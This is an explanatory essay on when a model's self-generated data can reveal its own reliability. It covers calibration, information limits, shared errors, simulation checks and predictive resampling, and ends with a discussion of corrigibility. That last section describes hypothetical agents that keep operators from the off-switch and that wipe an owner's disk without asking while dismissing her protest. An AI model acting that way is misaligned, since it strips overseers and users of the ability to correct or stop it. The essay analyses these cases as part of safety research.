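# When a model's self-generated data can be trusted to assess its own reliability

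## What a model can learn about itself from its own data

Self-generated data are labels, answers or whole examples that a machine-learning model, or a copy of it, produces. People use them mainly when other data are scarce or expensive. A hospital may have a million scans but expert labels for only two thousand. A company may want to know how its new chatbot will behave with users before it has any. The model can produce the missing data cheaply and in any quantity, but its own reliability is in doubt.

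Self-generated data vary in how much of their content comes from outside the model. When a classifier labels unlabelled photographs, the photographs are real and only the labels are guesses. A guess treated as the true label is called a pseudo-label. When a user samples fifty answers to one question from a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next), only the question comes from outside. When a model generates whole cases, such as a thousand artificial years of rainfall, all of the data come from the model.

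People use a model's self-generated data to measure its reliability and to train models. A developer with no answer key can check how often the model's answers agree with each other and treat agreement as a sign of reliability. In training, the same model or its successor learns from the outputs. These uses overlap because a developer who trains a model on its own best outputs first has to decide which outputs are best.

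### Confidence and the answer key

Calibration is a common standard of reliability. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. Similarly, if a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Language models can be badly calibrated. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports that Qwen, an open Chinese model, was more than 99% confident in its answers to 68.9% of English medical questions, but only 65.6% of those answers were right.

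A model can also be well calibrated and still be poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. *On Individual Risk* (2014) points out that a forecaster in a place where it rains half the time can announce 50% every day and be calibrated without knowing anything about tomorrow. The medical study found something similar in a second model, Jais. Rescaling its confidence reduced the calibration error, but mostly by moving the confidence of every answer towards the average success rate. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 58% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

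Nobody could have worked out these figures without an answer key. The key is an outside check, meaning information about the truth that does not come from the model, such as a human label, a measurement, or the result of running a program. The model's own data cannot replace the key, and a theorem that the statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 explains why. Suppose a forecaster starts from a probability distribution over everything that might happen and updates it strictly by the rules of probability. According to the summary of the theorem in *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), this forecaster must assign probability 1 to being well calibrated in the long run. The forecaster uses the same distribution to make its forecasts and to judge how likely they are to fail. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) asks whether such certainty is rational, given that no forecasting system is calibrated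 on every possible sequence of events.

So a forecaster passes any test whose outcomes are drawn from its own distribution, however wrong that distribution is. Language models are not coherent in Dawid's sense, so a self-test can sometimes reveal a contradiction, such as when a model states 95% confidence in an answer that appears in only half of its samples. Failing such a test is informative, but a model can pass and still be wrong about a great deal.

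### Why samples add nothing about the world

Information theory has a more general version of this argument. The world shapes the training data, the data shape the model, and the model produces the samples:

world → data → model → samples

In the chain from the world (X) to the data (D) to the model (Z), each stage depends on earlier ones only through the stage just before it. The data processing inequality is the theorem that information about the first stage cannot increase along such a chain, so I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D). Here I(X; Z) is the mutual information between X and Z, the amount by which learning Z reduces uncertainty about X.

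The proof counts in two ways the information that D and Z together carry about X. The total equals what D carries plus what Z adds, and it also equals what Z carries plus what D adds. Z adds nothing to D, because the training procedure made Z from D and some random numbers. What D adds to Z cannot be negative, so D carries at least as much information about X as Z does. The same reasoning covers the step from model to samples.

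Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to models that train on their own output. They stress that random sampling doesn't solve the problem, because it changes which answers the model produces without basing any of them on more information. In statistics, *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) similarly proves that a synthetic sample contains no more Fisher information (a measure of how precisely data pin down an unknown quantity) than the real sample used to generate it. A researcher who generates 20,000 synthetic patients from 200 real ones therefore can't justify narrower error bars.

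Two things can still bring in information. Real inputs can, even without labels, because a pile of unlabelled scans shows what scans look like. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) adds a condition: this helps only if the way the inputs are distributed is linked to the way labels depend on them, as it would be if scans of the same disease formed a cluster. The other route is an outside check. If a signal S from outside influences the training, the bound on the next model Z′ becomes

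I(X; Z′) ≤ I(X; Z) + I(X; S | Z),

where the last term is what the check reveals about the world beyond what the model already holds. If the check is only another product of the model, that term is zero.

Li and colleagues describe how this goes wrong in practice. They trained a judge model to decide whether replies met a user's requirements, which it had to infer itself, and then repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts. Although the replies stayed the same, the judge accepted fewer each round until it rejected nearly all of them. Its critiques looked plausible at every step.

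Evidence from ordinary text generation is milder. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) continued training two open OLMo-2 models on a billion tokens (word fragments) of their own unprompted text per round. After three rounds, the smaller model's average score on six benchmarks had fallen from 59.9 to 58.6, and the larger model's from 65.3 to 63.6. Filtering the text by how predictable it was to the model did not produce a gain. The same amount of real text raised the smaller model's average but left the larger model's about where it started.

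### What the model holds but does not show

The essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, on gwern.net, complains that the data processing inequality "means much less than meets the eye". The complaint is reasonable because mutual information counts everything that an observer with unlimited computing power could extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an intercepted message in code. Decrypting the message adds no information in the formal sense, but nobody can use the content until that is done. The paper defines a measure of usable information that depends on what a given observer can compute, and processing can increase it.

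Sampling from a model can work like decryption, making information the model already has easier to use. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, build on the observation that models are often better at checking answers than producing them. They drew 50 answers to each problem and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This often beat the model's default answer, without any outside information. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) reports that even fine-tuning on text generated without a prompt can bring out abilities a model already had, provided that the model that generated the text and the model trained on it are compatible. This finding is in some tension with the OLMo-2 result, but neither conflicts with the inequality.

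How much a model knows beyond what its outputs show is less clear. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three open models, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and trained a simple classifier to pick out right answers from the models' internal activations. The classifier was on average 40% better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than any score based on the models' output probabilities. On 9% of the questions, it put the correct answer first even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 tries. But the classifier had learned from answers graded against the truth, so its success depended partly on an outside check. Later results are more modest. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that internal activations improved error detection only slightly over using the outputs alone. *Geometry of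 Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a gain of at most three percentage points over simple features of the question. Its proposed explanation is that the model itself determines whether it refuses a question, so the refusal must leave a trace inside it, but whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model may not represent that.

Game-playing programs seem to be a harder case for the inequality. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point to AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself, without learning from human games. They conclude that computation can create information for a learner with limited computing power. That seems right, but AlphaZero also had an outside check that most self-trained models lack, because the rules of the game determined who won regardless of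 how the program evaluated the position. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which the generator and learner both start from random settings and see no natural text, but the learner still becomes better at predicting natural text later. The learner acquires general structure that carries over to text, but it would not be expected to know specific facts, such as the capital of France.

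A model's samples are also direct evidence of how it behaves, including how often it refuses, how much its answers vary, and whether it responds differently when the wording changes. But it is a mistake to treat these measurements of behaviour as measurements of correctness.

### Errors that repeat

Comparing a model's outputs across samples, copies or prompts reveals random errors, which vary between them, but not errors they share. Averaging can also reduce random errors. Measurement science has long made a similar distinction. JCGM, the joint committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of measurement error that varies unpredictably over repeated measurements, relative to the average of infinitely many repetitions. Systematic error stays constant or varies predictably, and JCGM defines it relative to a true value or a measurement standard.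 For example, if a bathroom scale always reads two kilos heavy, its owner needs another scale to discover the error.

Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions many times. It gets the same 70 right every time. On each of another 20, it gives the right answer half the time and one particular wrong answer the other half. On each of the last 10, it gives the same wrong answer every time. Someone without an answer key asks every question twice and counts the questions where the two answers differ.

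| Questions | The model's answers | Expected errors | Expected disagreements between two samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | always right | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | right half the time | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | always the same wrong answer | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | | 20 | 10 |

The true error rate is 20%, but the two samples disagree on only 10% of the questions. The ten repeated errors never show up as disagreement. More sampling does not help, because a model that got those ten right every time would produce the same pattern of agreement but have half the error rate. (The second model's disagreement rate equals its error rate, which happens only under conditions discussed later.) With many samples, the first model looks certain on 80 questions but is right on only 70 of them, or 87.5%, so it is overconfident on the questions where its samples always agree.

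Someone who looks up the true answers to 20 of those 80 questions, chosen at random, has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten errors.

Real models sometimes give the same wrong answer every time they are sampled. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 extra samples per question and identified the wrong answers that every sample repeated. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. A detector based on disagreement between samples did well on the inconsistent errors but no better than chance on the repeated ones.

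*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured how much of a model's error on numerical questions is shared across its repeated answers. The study collected 2.5 million answers from 15 small and mid-sized open models to questions that call for a rough estimate. It split each error into the model's average error on that question, which all its answers share, and the single answer's deviation from that average. Averaging N answers divides the variance of the deviations by N but does not reduce the shared error. The shared error made up about 91% of the variance in the typical model, so averaging thirty answers cut the error by only 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, averaging would have cut it by 74% to 79%. When copies of a model debated their answers over three rounds, the spread within a group fell by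 93%, but the shared error did not change.

A different model makes a better check than a copy, though how much better depends on the task. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which one Qwen model repeated the same error in every sample and found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of them. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The 9.6% and 87% aren't directly comparable, because the first includes questions the second model got right, while the other covers only models that were wrong and had few wrong options to choose from. Still, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models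 from the same developer, so this kind of check may weaken as models improve.

One source of shared error is misspecification, which *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) defines as the case where no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. The simplest example is a straight line fitted to a curve. More data does not fix the problem, because standard inference then becomes more confident in the least bad of the wrong options, as *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) explains. Every dataset the straight-line model simulates will also follow a straight line, so detecting the problem requires comparing simulated data with real observations, as *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) recommends.

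These points suggest a few questions to ask about any case of self-assessment. Did the model generate labels, repeated answers, or the whole situation? What came from outside the model, and did it stay independent throughout? Would anything in the procedure have come out differently if the model had been wrong in the same way every time?

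## Simulating data from a fitted statistical model

Statisticians were generating data from their own models long before language models existed, and many of their models are simple enough to work out exactly which errors a simulation can reveal. One common method, the parametric bootstrap, uses a single dataset to estimate how far off an estimate is likely to be. For an average, a statistician fits a model to the data, such as a normal distribution with the sample's mean and standard deviation, then draws a thousand artificial datasets of the same size from it and computes the mean of each. The standard deviation of those means is the estimated standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value.

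This works if the fitted model describes how the data arose. Suppose a clinic takes the blood pressure of 100 patients with the same monitor. The readings have a standard deviation of 10, and any two of them have a correlation of 0.1, because the monitor reads high or low by an unknown amount that affects every patient. For n readings with standard deviation σ and pairwise correlation ρ, the standard error of the mean satisfies

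(standard error)² = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Here the variance of the estimate is 1 × (1 + 9.9) = 10.9, so the standard error is about 3.3. A bootstrap that assumes independent readings leaves out the factor (1 + 9.9). It also slightly underestimates σ, because an error that shifts every reading by the same amount does not spread them out. The sample's standard deviation will be about 9.5, so the bootstrap reports a standard error of about 0.95. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate should contain the true mean 95% of the time, but this interval's coverage, the percentage of the time it does so, is only about 43%.

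More simulation does not help. A thousand artificial datasets determine the figure of 0.95 to within about 0.02, and a million to within about 0.001, but all of them consist of independent readings. Taking more real readings with the same monitor makes the overconfidence worse:

| Readings from one monitor | Bootstrap standard error | True standard error | Coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
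| 100 | 0.95 | 3.30 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 3.18 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 3.16 | 5% |

The clinic needs a second instrument because readings from any one monitor, though independent of each other, are centered on the wrong value.

### Checking the computation

Simulation is much better at finding mistakes in a calculation. In Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts with a prior, a distribution describing which parameter values are plausible before seeing the data, and uses the data to turn it into a posterior. For most models of any complexity, a program can only approximate the posterior, and the program may contain bugs. Simulation-based calibration (SBC) tests it as follows:

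1. Draw a parameter value from the prior and treat it as the truth.
2. Simulate a dataset from the model using that value.
3. Run the inference program on the dataset and collect, say, 99 draws from the posterior.
4. Record the rank of the true value, meaning how many of the 99 draws fall below it.
5. Repeat many times and check whether the ranks from 0 to 99 are equally common.

The ranks should be equally common because there are two equivalent ways to generate a parameter θ together with a dataset y. One can draw the parameter first and then the data, or draw the data first and then a parameter from the posterior for those data:

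p(θ) p(y | θ) = p(y) p(θ | y).

So for any given dataset, the "true" value is a draw from the posterior. If the program is correct, its 99 draws come from the same distribution, so the true value has a 1/100 chance of taking each possible rank among them.

The pattern of ranks in a failed check also indicates what is wrong with the computed posterior. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (Dax, Heimel and Louppe, 2026) explains that the ranks pile up at both ends if the posterior is too narrow. They cluster in the middle if it is too wide.

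SBC compares a program's inferences with known parameter values, but the model supplies both those values and the simulated data. The test can therefore show that the program and the simulator disagree, but not whether either matches the world. In the clinic example, a program that assumes independent readings would pass because the simulated readings would also be independent. If an analyst added a monitor error to the simulator but not to the program, the ranks would pile up at the ends, but only someone who already suspected the monitor would think to do this. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023) state in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that SBC cannot detect a mismatch between the model and the process behind the real data. The same limit would apply to an agent that simulates its own learning of what people value.

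Ward, Cannon and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism*, studied neural networks that learn from simulations to infer a simulator's parameters. Earlier work had found these networks reliable, but had tested them on data from the same simulator they had learned from. When Ward and colleagues introduced realistic differences between the simulator and the observed data, the standard method gave misleading and erratic posteriors.

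Even as a test of computation, ordinary SBC can pass a program that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior. The true value also came from the prior, so its rank among those draws is uniform. Modrák and colleagues showed that the problem disappears if the analyst also ranks a quantity that depends on the data, and they recommend the likelihood, the probability of the data given a parameter value. Dax and colleagues still list the problem as a limitation, which it is for checks that rank only the parameters.

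For example, suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal prior probability, and the simulator tosses it ten times. A program that ignores the tosses returns each value half the time, and the rank of the true value has the same distribution as it would for a correct program (with ties broken at random). But the observed tosses are nearly always more likely under the true value than under the other, so ranking by likelihood puts the true value near the top far too often. Modrák and colleagues prove that, with suitable quantities of this kind, SBC can in principle detect any mismatch between the simulator and the inference program.

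SBC can also miss errors because it averages over the whole prior. Answers that are too high in one region and too low in another may cancel out, and the simulations may rarely visit a small region where the program fails. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, therefore concentrate the test on parameter values that are plausible given the real data. They draw a "true" value from the posterior for the real data and simulate new data from it. They then run the program on the real and simulated data together and rank the true value among the resulting draws. They argue that this can reveal bias even though the program under test also produces the first posterior, because a biased program is very unlikely to stay consistent with itself when it receives more data.

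One example is a model of 50 groups with five observations each. Two ways of coding the model failed in a small region of the parameter space. Ordinary SBC missed this even with many repetitions, but posterior SBC found it. In another example, ordinary SBC reported a problem at parameter values that the real data had already ruled out. Posterior SBC is probably the more useful test for someone with one dataset to analyse. It still does not compare the simulated data with the real data, so the clinic's model would also pass.

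### Comparing simulations with real data

A posterior predictive check compares the real data with many datasets simulated from the fitted model. The analyst computes a statistic for each dataset, such as the largest value or the average squared distance from the model's prediction. If the real data's statistic is extreme compared with the simulated values, the model does not reproduce that feature of the data. The usual summary is a p-value, the share of simulated datasets whose statistic is at least as large as the real one.

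Dax and colleagues describe this as one of the few diagnostics that respond to a wrong simulator. However, a failure could come from either the simulator or the inference, and a pass shows only that the model reproduces the statistic the analyst chose.

The check is also weaker than it looks because it uses the same data to fit the model and to test it. Fitting pulls the model towards the data, so the simulated datasets tend to resemble the real one even if the model is wrong. *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) demonstrates this with a regression that has 50 observations and 100 unknown coefficients, enough to fit random noise. When the prior allowed the coefficients to vary widely, the estimates were far from the true values, but the ordinary check did not reject the model.

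They instead fit the model to one part of the data and compare its simulations with the rest. This holdout check rejected the overfitted models and kept the sound ones. Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, independently proposed the same check. They explain that the ordinary check's p-values cluster away from 0 and 1, so the check seldom flags a wrong model. For a correct model, the holdout p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in large samples, which gives them their usual meaning. Moran and colleagues found that correcting the ordinary p-values afterwards fixes the false alarm rate but does not restore the power to detect a wrong model.

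Even on held-out data, a check can miss a misspecified model if the statistic is badly chosen. Li and Huggins show that this may happen with a single split, however much data there is, when the model gets the statistic's average value right. For instance, if the model assumes too large a variance and the analyst checks only the mean, the model will almost never fail the check. They also propose a version that uses several splits, whose chance of detecting a wrong model approaches 1 as the dataset grows.

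The source of the held-out data also matters. If the clinic sets aside 50 of its 100 readings, those readings contain the same monitor error and the model passes. Suppose the clinic instead compares its average with that of 100 similar patients measured on another clinic's monitor. The independence model predicts a typical difference of about 1.3 between the two averages, but the actual typical difference is about 4.7. A standard test at the 5% level would detect the problem about 57% of the time. With held-out readings from the original monitor, the chance is no better than the 5% false alarm rate.

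### Imputing observations that nobody made

The methods so far use simulation to test an estimate or a program. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, instead use it to define uncertainty about a parameter. In their view, a statistician is unsure of a population's mean only because some of the population is missing from the data. With complete data, the statistician could calculate the mean. Their procedure, which they call predictive resampling, therefore fills in the missing observations by simulation.

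A program first forecasts the next observation from the data so far. It draws a value from that forecast, adds the value to the dataset as if it were real, and updates the forecast. After thousands of these steps, it calculates the mean of the completed dataset. It repeats the whole process many times, starting from the original data each time. Each run ends with a different mean, and the distribution of these means is the martingale posterior.

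The simplest version is equivalent to drawing from an urn that holds the real observations. The statistician draws one at random, returns it along with a copy, and repeats, which gives the Bayesian bootstrap. In the original bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, the statistician returns each observation without a copy and stops when the new sample is as large as the real one.

Fong and colleagues illustrate the method with ten observations from a normal distribution with a true mean of 2 and a known standard deviation of 1. Bayes' rule gives a posterior centred on 1.84 with a standard deviation of 0.30. They repeatedly extended the ten observations with 1,000 simulated ones, and the resulting estimates closely matched that posterior. By a theorem Joseph Doob proved in 1949, the match is exact in the limit, provided the forecasts also come from Bayes' rule.

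For the method to make sense with other forecasts, the imputed data must not push the forecast in any particular direction. If Pᵢ is the forecast after i observations, the condition is

average of Pᵢ₊₁ over possible next observations = Pᵢ.

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. One imputed observation can change the forecast, but the changes must average to zero. Otherwise the program would be learning from data it made up. *Variational predictive resampling* (Battaglia, Cortinovis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the procedure can still converge to a well-defined posterior when the average change is not exactly zero, if these small drifts shrink fast enough for their total to stay finite.

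Neither condition makes the forecasts correct. *Bagged Martingale Posteriors* (Wang, Fong and Frazier, 2026) gives an example in which the forecast of the mean satisfies the martingale condition but the program assumes half the true variance. In theory, the resulting 95% intervals contain the true mean about 83% of the time. In repeated simulations, coverage ranged from 77% to 86%.

A similar shortfall appeared in a regression with 250 observations and 200 coefficients, 50 of them nonzero. The program assumed that the noise had the same variance everywhere, but in some of the data it was five times as large. Coverage for the nonzero coefficients was 78.5%. The exact Bayesian posterior under the same assumption had nearly the same coverage, 78.7%, so the shortfall came from the model rather than the imputation.

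Their repair, called bagging, starts the simulations from many random resamples of the real data instead of from the same dataset each time. This adds the variation among the real observations to the variation the model predicts. In the regression, coverage rose to 92.4%, but the intervals became about four times as wide. When the model is correct, bagging typically doubles the variance, so the intervals are wider than they need to be. The guarantee also applies to the value the procedure converges to with unlimited data, which may differ from the truth if the model is biased.

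Bagging would not solve the clinic's problem either, because resampling individual readings treats them as independent. The reported standard error would rise from 0.95 to only about 1.34, still far below 3.3.

Sometimes, though, more simulation really is the answer. *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026)

 studies models of directions, such as compass bearings. In that paper's tests, coverage of the 95% intervals fell to 88–89% when there were 500 real observations and each run stopped after 1,000 imputed ones. For a simple mean, stopping at that point leaves out a third of the variance, which would by itself reduce coverage to about 89%. Longer runs would recover the missing part, because the problem is an unfinished calculation and not a wrong assumption.

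### Testing the condition on language models

A language model also predicts what comes next from what came before, so it could run predictive resampling on its own output. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) describes a hypothetical drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial. The company asks a language model to fill in the other 50, repeats this many times, and uses the completed datasets to decide whether to stop the trial early. The order of the patients carries no information, so the prediction for patient 51 should be the same, on average, whether or not the model has first imputed results for other patients.

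Falck and colleagues tested this on sequences of zeros and ones, numbers from a normal distribution, and short statements about patients' symptoms and diseases, all simple data whose true distribution they knew. They put a sequence in the prompt, had the model continue it many times, and checked two things: the average imputed value should not drift along the sequence, and the relationship between an imputed value and later ones should not depend on how far apart they are. They compared each model's results with the range expected from a Bayesian model.

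The models included Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now several generations old. With 50 zeros and ones in the prompt, most models stayed within the expected range over 25 imputed values, but GPT-4 did not in some settings. Violations were more common over 100 imputed values. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test with normally distributed numbers, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed the test with patients.

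Falck and colleagues also tested whether the models' uncertainty shrank at the right rate as the prompt included more data. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had little data. The researchers concluded that these models do not learn from examples in a prompt in a Bayesian way. They call the drift "introspective hallucination" because a model changes its predictions by querying itself. The evidence is good for the artificial tasks they chose, but they acknowledge that these tasks differ from ordinary uses of language models.

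Later work mostly accepts the violations and disputes how much they matter. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measured how much worse a model's next prediction is than that of an ideal Bayesian predictor. After 256 zeros and ones, the gap was 0.020 bits per prediction for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 bits for one with 14 billion. (Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives one bit.) These gaps are small, which is a good reason not to dismiss the models' predictions just because they fail an exact test. But they apply to a single prediction from data supplied in the prompt. Predictive resampling feeds hundreds of predictions back into the model, so small errors could build up.

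*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) tries to reduce the violations by encouraging a model to give the same predictions when its examples are reordered, and by filtering out generated data that break the Bayesian assumptions.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its previous answers visible. On a commonsense question, the average probabilities it gave to the options drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilized. First showing the model five answers it had given independently removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale condition but does not prove it.

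They also report that once the probabilities had settled, calibration was better on standard benchmarks, which have answer keys, with no loss of accuracy. They suggest the probabilities may settle because a model that already strongly favors one option tends to keep repeating it, and its earlier answers then reinforce the later ones. This could happen just as easily with a wrong option as with the right one.

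## An agent that simulates its own mistakes before overriding a person

The 2020 essay *Corrigibility as Outside View*, by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, describes a computer assistant that is about to do something drastic because it is sure its boss would want it. Before acting, the assistant simulates itself working for many imagined bosses. Because it made them up, it knows what each one wants and can count how often it was right in the runs where it became just as sure. All the data are self-generated, as in simulation-based calibration, but the assistant uses them to decide whether to act on its own judgement or leave the decision to a person.

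Taking the outside view means predicting how a case will turn out from the record of similar cases, and giving less weight to one's own impression of it. In one of Turner's examples, a person feels that a project will take a week, remembers that earlier "one-week" projects took longer, and allows extra time. In another, a ruler sincerely expects to do good with total power but declines it, knowing that such power has usually ended badly.

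### Why an agent might stop deferring

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes this as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. In the simplest case, the agent lets its operators switch it off even if it could achieve more of its goal by staying on. Designers want this because they may have given the agent the wrong goal. An agent with the wrong goal has a reason to resist correction, because it would stop pursuing that goal once corrected.

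One proposed solution is to make the agent unsure of its goal and have it assume that people know more about the goal than it does. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment, explains why this might work for a while and then fail. In its example, an agent considers three possible goals, U₁, U₂ and U₃, equally likely. It starts to pursue U₁, sees its programmers walking towards the off-switch, and concludes that U₁ is wrong. The other two goals now have a probability of 50% each. The agent can pursue a compromise between them, with outcome u, or shut down and let people pursue what they want, with outcome v₂ if U₂ is right and v₃ if U₃ is right. It prefers to shut down if

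0.5 U₂(u) + 0.5 U₃(u) < 0.5 U₂(v₂) + 0.5 U₃(v₃).

Suppose the compromise between the two goals scores 4 out of 10 on either one, and people, who know which goal is right, score 7 on that goal. The agent shuts down, even if it would do better than people once it knew the right goal.

But the agent can also avoid being shut down, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself. If it expects to score 9 this way, it will keep people away from the switch. It can resist before it has learned the right goal, because it can already foresee that it will learn it.

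Arbital also considers an agent that believes it cannot learn the goal by watching people, but this doesn't help. The agent defers only if it thinks people act on the right goal, in which case their actions are evidence about it. If no observation could show which goal is right, the agent would pursue the average of the remaining goals as if that were a fixed goal.

This matters because the agent may never have considered the right goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that people have supposedly programmed to optimize their preferences. It plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Once it learns the colour, it needs no more information from people.

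### Counting mistakes on imagined people

Turner wants an agent to override a person only when it really does know better, and suggests that it could find out by simulation. The agent needs a model of people and must know its own initial state, so that it can rerun its learning from the beginning. Turner's pseudocode has four steps:

1. Generate many imagined people. Each one is a pair, consisting of a set of values and a "rationality", which describes how the person acts on those values, including any mistakes.
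2. For each imagined person, simulate the agent's own learning algorithm interacting with that person and trying to learn the values.
3. Find the runs in which the simulated agent reaches the same point as the real one, such as considering whether to disable its off-switch.
4. Count how often the simulated agent's beliefs about the person's values are correct in those runs.

Suppose an owner tells an agent to "clear the computer", and the agent is 99% sure that this means wiping the disk. It generates 1,000 imagined owners. Five of them say "clear the computer" and want the disk wiped. Another 45 say the same thing but only want a tidier desktop. The other 950 don't say it. The agent's learning algorithm takes words literally, so it concludes that it should wipe the disk for all 50 owners who said it, and is right about only 5 of them, or 10%.

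Whether 10% is enough depends on the stakes. Suppose an unwanted wipe is 20 times as bad as the delay from asking an owner who did want one. Then the agent should act without asking only if its chance p of being right satisfies p > 20(1 − p), which requires p to be above about 95%. Its chance here is lower, so it asks first.

The simulation found a real flaw in the agent's learning algorithm, which ignored careless speakers even though the agent's model of people includes them. An agent that applied Bayes' rule to the same model would have reached 5/(5 + 45) = 10% without simulating anyone. Like Dawid's forecaster, an agent that updates perfectly always passes a test drawn from its own prior. The outside view can therefore correct an agent only when a bug, a shortcut or too little computing power keeps it from learning what its own model implies.

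This matters for Turner's claim that calibrated deference would avoid the problem of fully updated deference. Arbital suggests that a solution might need an agent with some kind of recursive belief in its own flaws, and Turner's proposal is one way to provide one. But Arbital also asks why an agent that receives evidence of its flaws would not update on it and then trust the result. Turner's agent could do that. Once it has repaired its literal-mindedness, its simulations will come out well and give it no further reason to defer.

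### An owner outside the model

Charlie Steiner raised the main objection in the comments on the essay. Steiner imagined an AI that models people as caring only about the physical state of the world, not the history that leads to it. Such an AI would put the world into a good state and keep it there unchanged, which is not what people want. Simulation would probably not reveal the mistake, because the obvious way to generate imagined people is to vary the settings of the AI's existing model. The simulated people would then all care only about states of the world too.

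In the wiping example, suppose the agent has repaired its learning algorithm. It now works for a woman who is giving away an old computer and has said she wants nothing left on it. Of 1,000 imagined owners, 50 again lead the agent to conclude that it should wipe the disk, and this time it is right about 49. That is 98%, above the 95% threshold, so it wipes her disk.

The agent models an owner's values as a ranking of what could be on the disk at the end. The real owner wants an empty disk, but she also wants the agent to ask before deleting anything. No simulated owner could object to not being asked, so the agent never counted deleting without asking as a mistake. The model is misspecified, and simulating more owners would not reveal this.

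| | Owner within the model | Owner outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined owners who lead to "wipe the disk" | 50 | 50 |
| Agent is right about | 5 | 49 |
| Simulated success rate | 10% | 98% |
| Agent's decision | ask | wipe |
| What the real owner wanted | a tidier desktop | to be asked first |

The agent may carry on even if the owner shouts at it to stop. Its model allows for human error, so it can treat her protest as a mistake by someone who really wants an empty disk. An agent that cannot represent a wish to be consulted, which corrigibility is meant to protect, will also underestimate the harm of overriding people.

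Steiner thought the simulations could reveal problems with what an agent had learned if it learned its behaviour from a reward signal and its simulations used a separate model of people. The objection applies to an agent that learns people's preferences through the same model that generates its test cases.

Turner agreed and wrote that these hidden modelling assumptions were a reason for pessimism about simple, concrete versions of the idea. Turner explained that the essay was meant to suggest a style of reasoning in which an agent asks how it came to believe that it is doing what people want. Steiner was not convinced that this adds anything, arguing that an agent that doubts its reasoning must have some standard of rightness and could simply choose the action that does best on average by that standard. Turner replied that this may be true of an ideal agent, but that thinking explicitly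 about how well one's own algorithm performs can still be useful.

Steiner's objection seems decisive against the pseudocode, and Turner did not really contest it. It is harder to assess Turner's broader hope that outside-view reasoning could make an agent more corrigible without assuming that its goal is already to do what people want. Another commenter argued that an agent with that goal would build a record of its own failures anyway, because the record would help it reach the goal. Turner agreed, but held on to the broader hope while admitting to being confused about whether it made sense. *Thoughts on Corrigibility*, which collects Turner's writings on the subject, describes them as not yet forming a coherent narrative.

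### Difficulties in writing the program

Turner's essay lists several obstacles to programming the procedure. One is symbol grounding, the problem of connecting a program's symbols to things in the world. The program needs definitions of "the human" and "disabling the off-switch" that still apply correctly when the agent encounters a new kind of switch.

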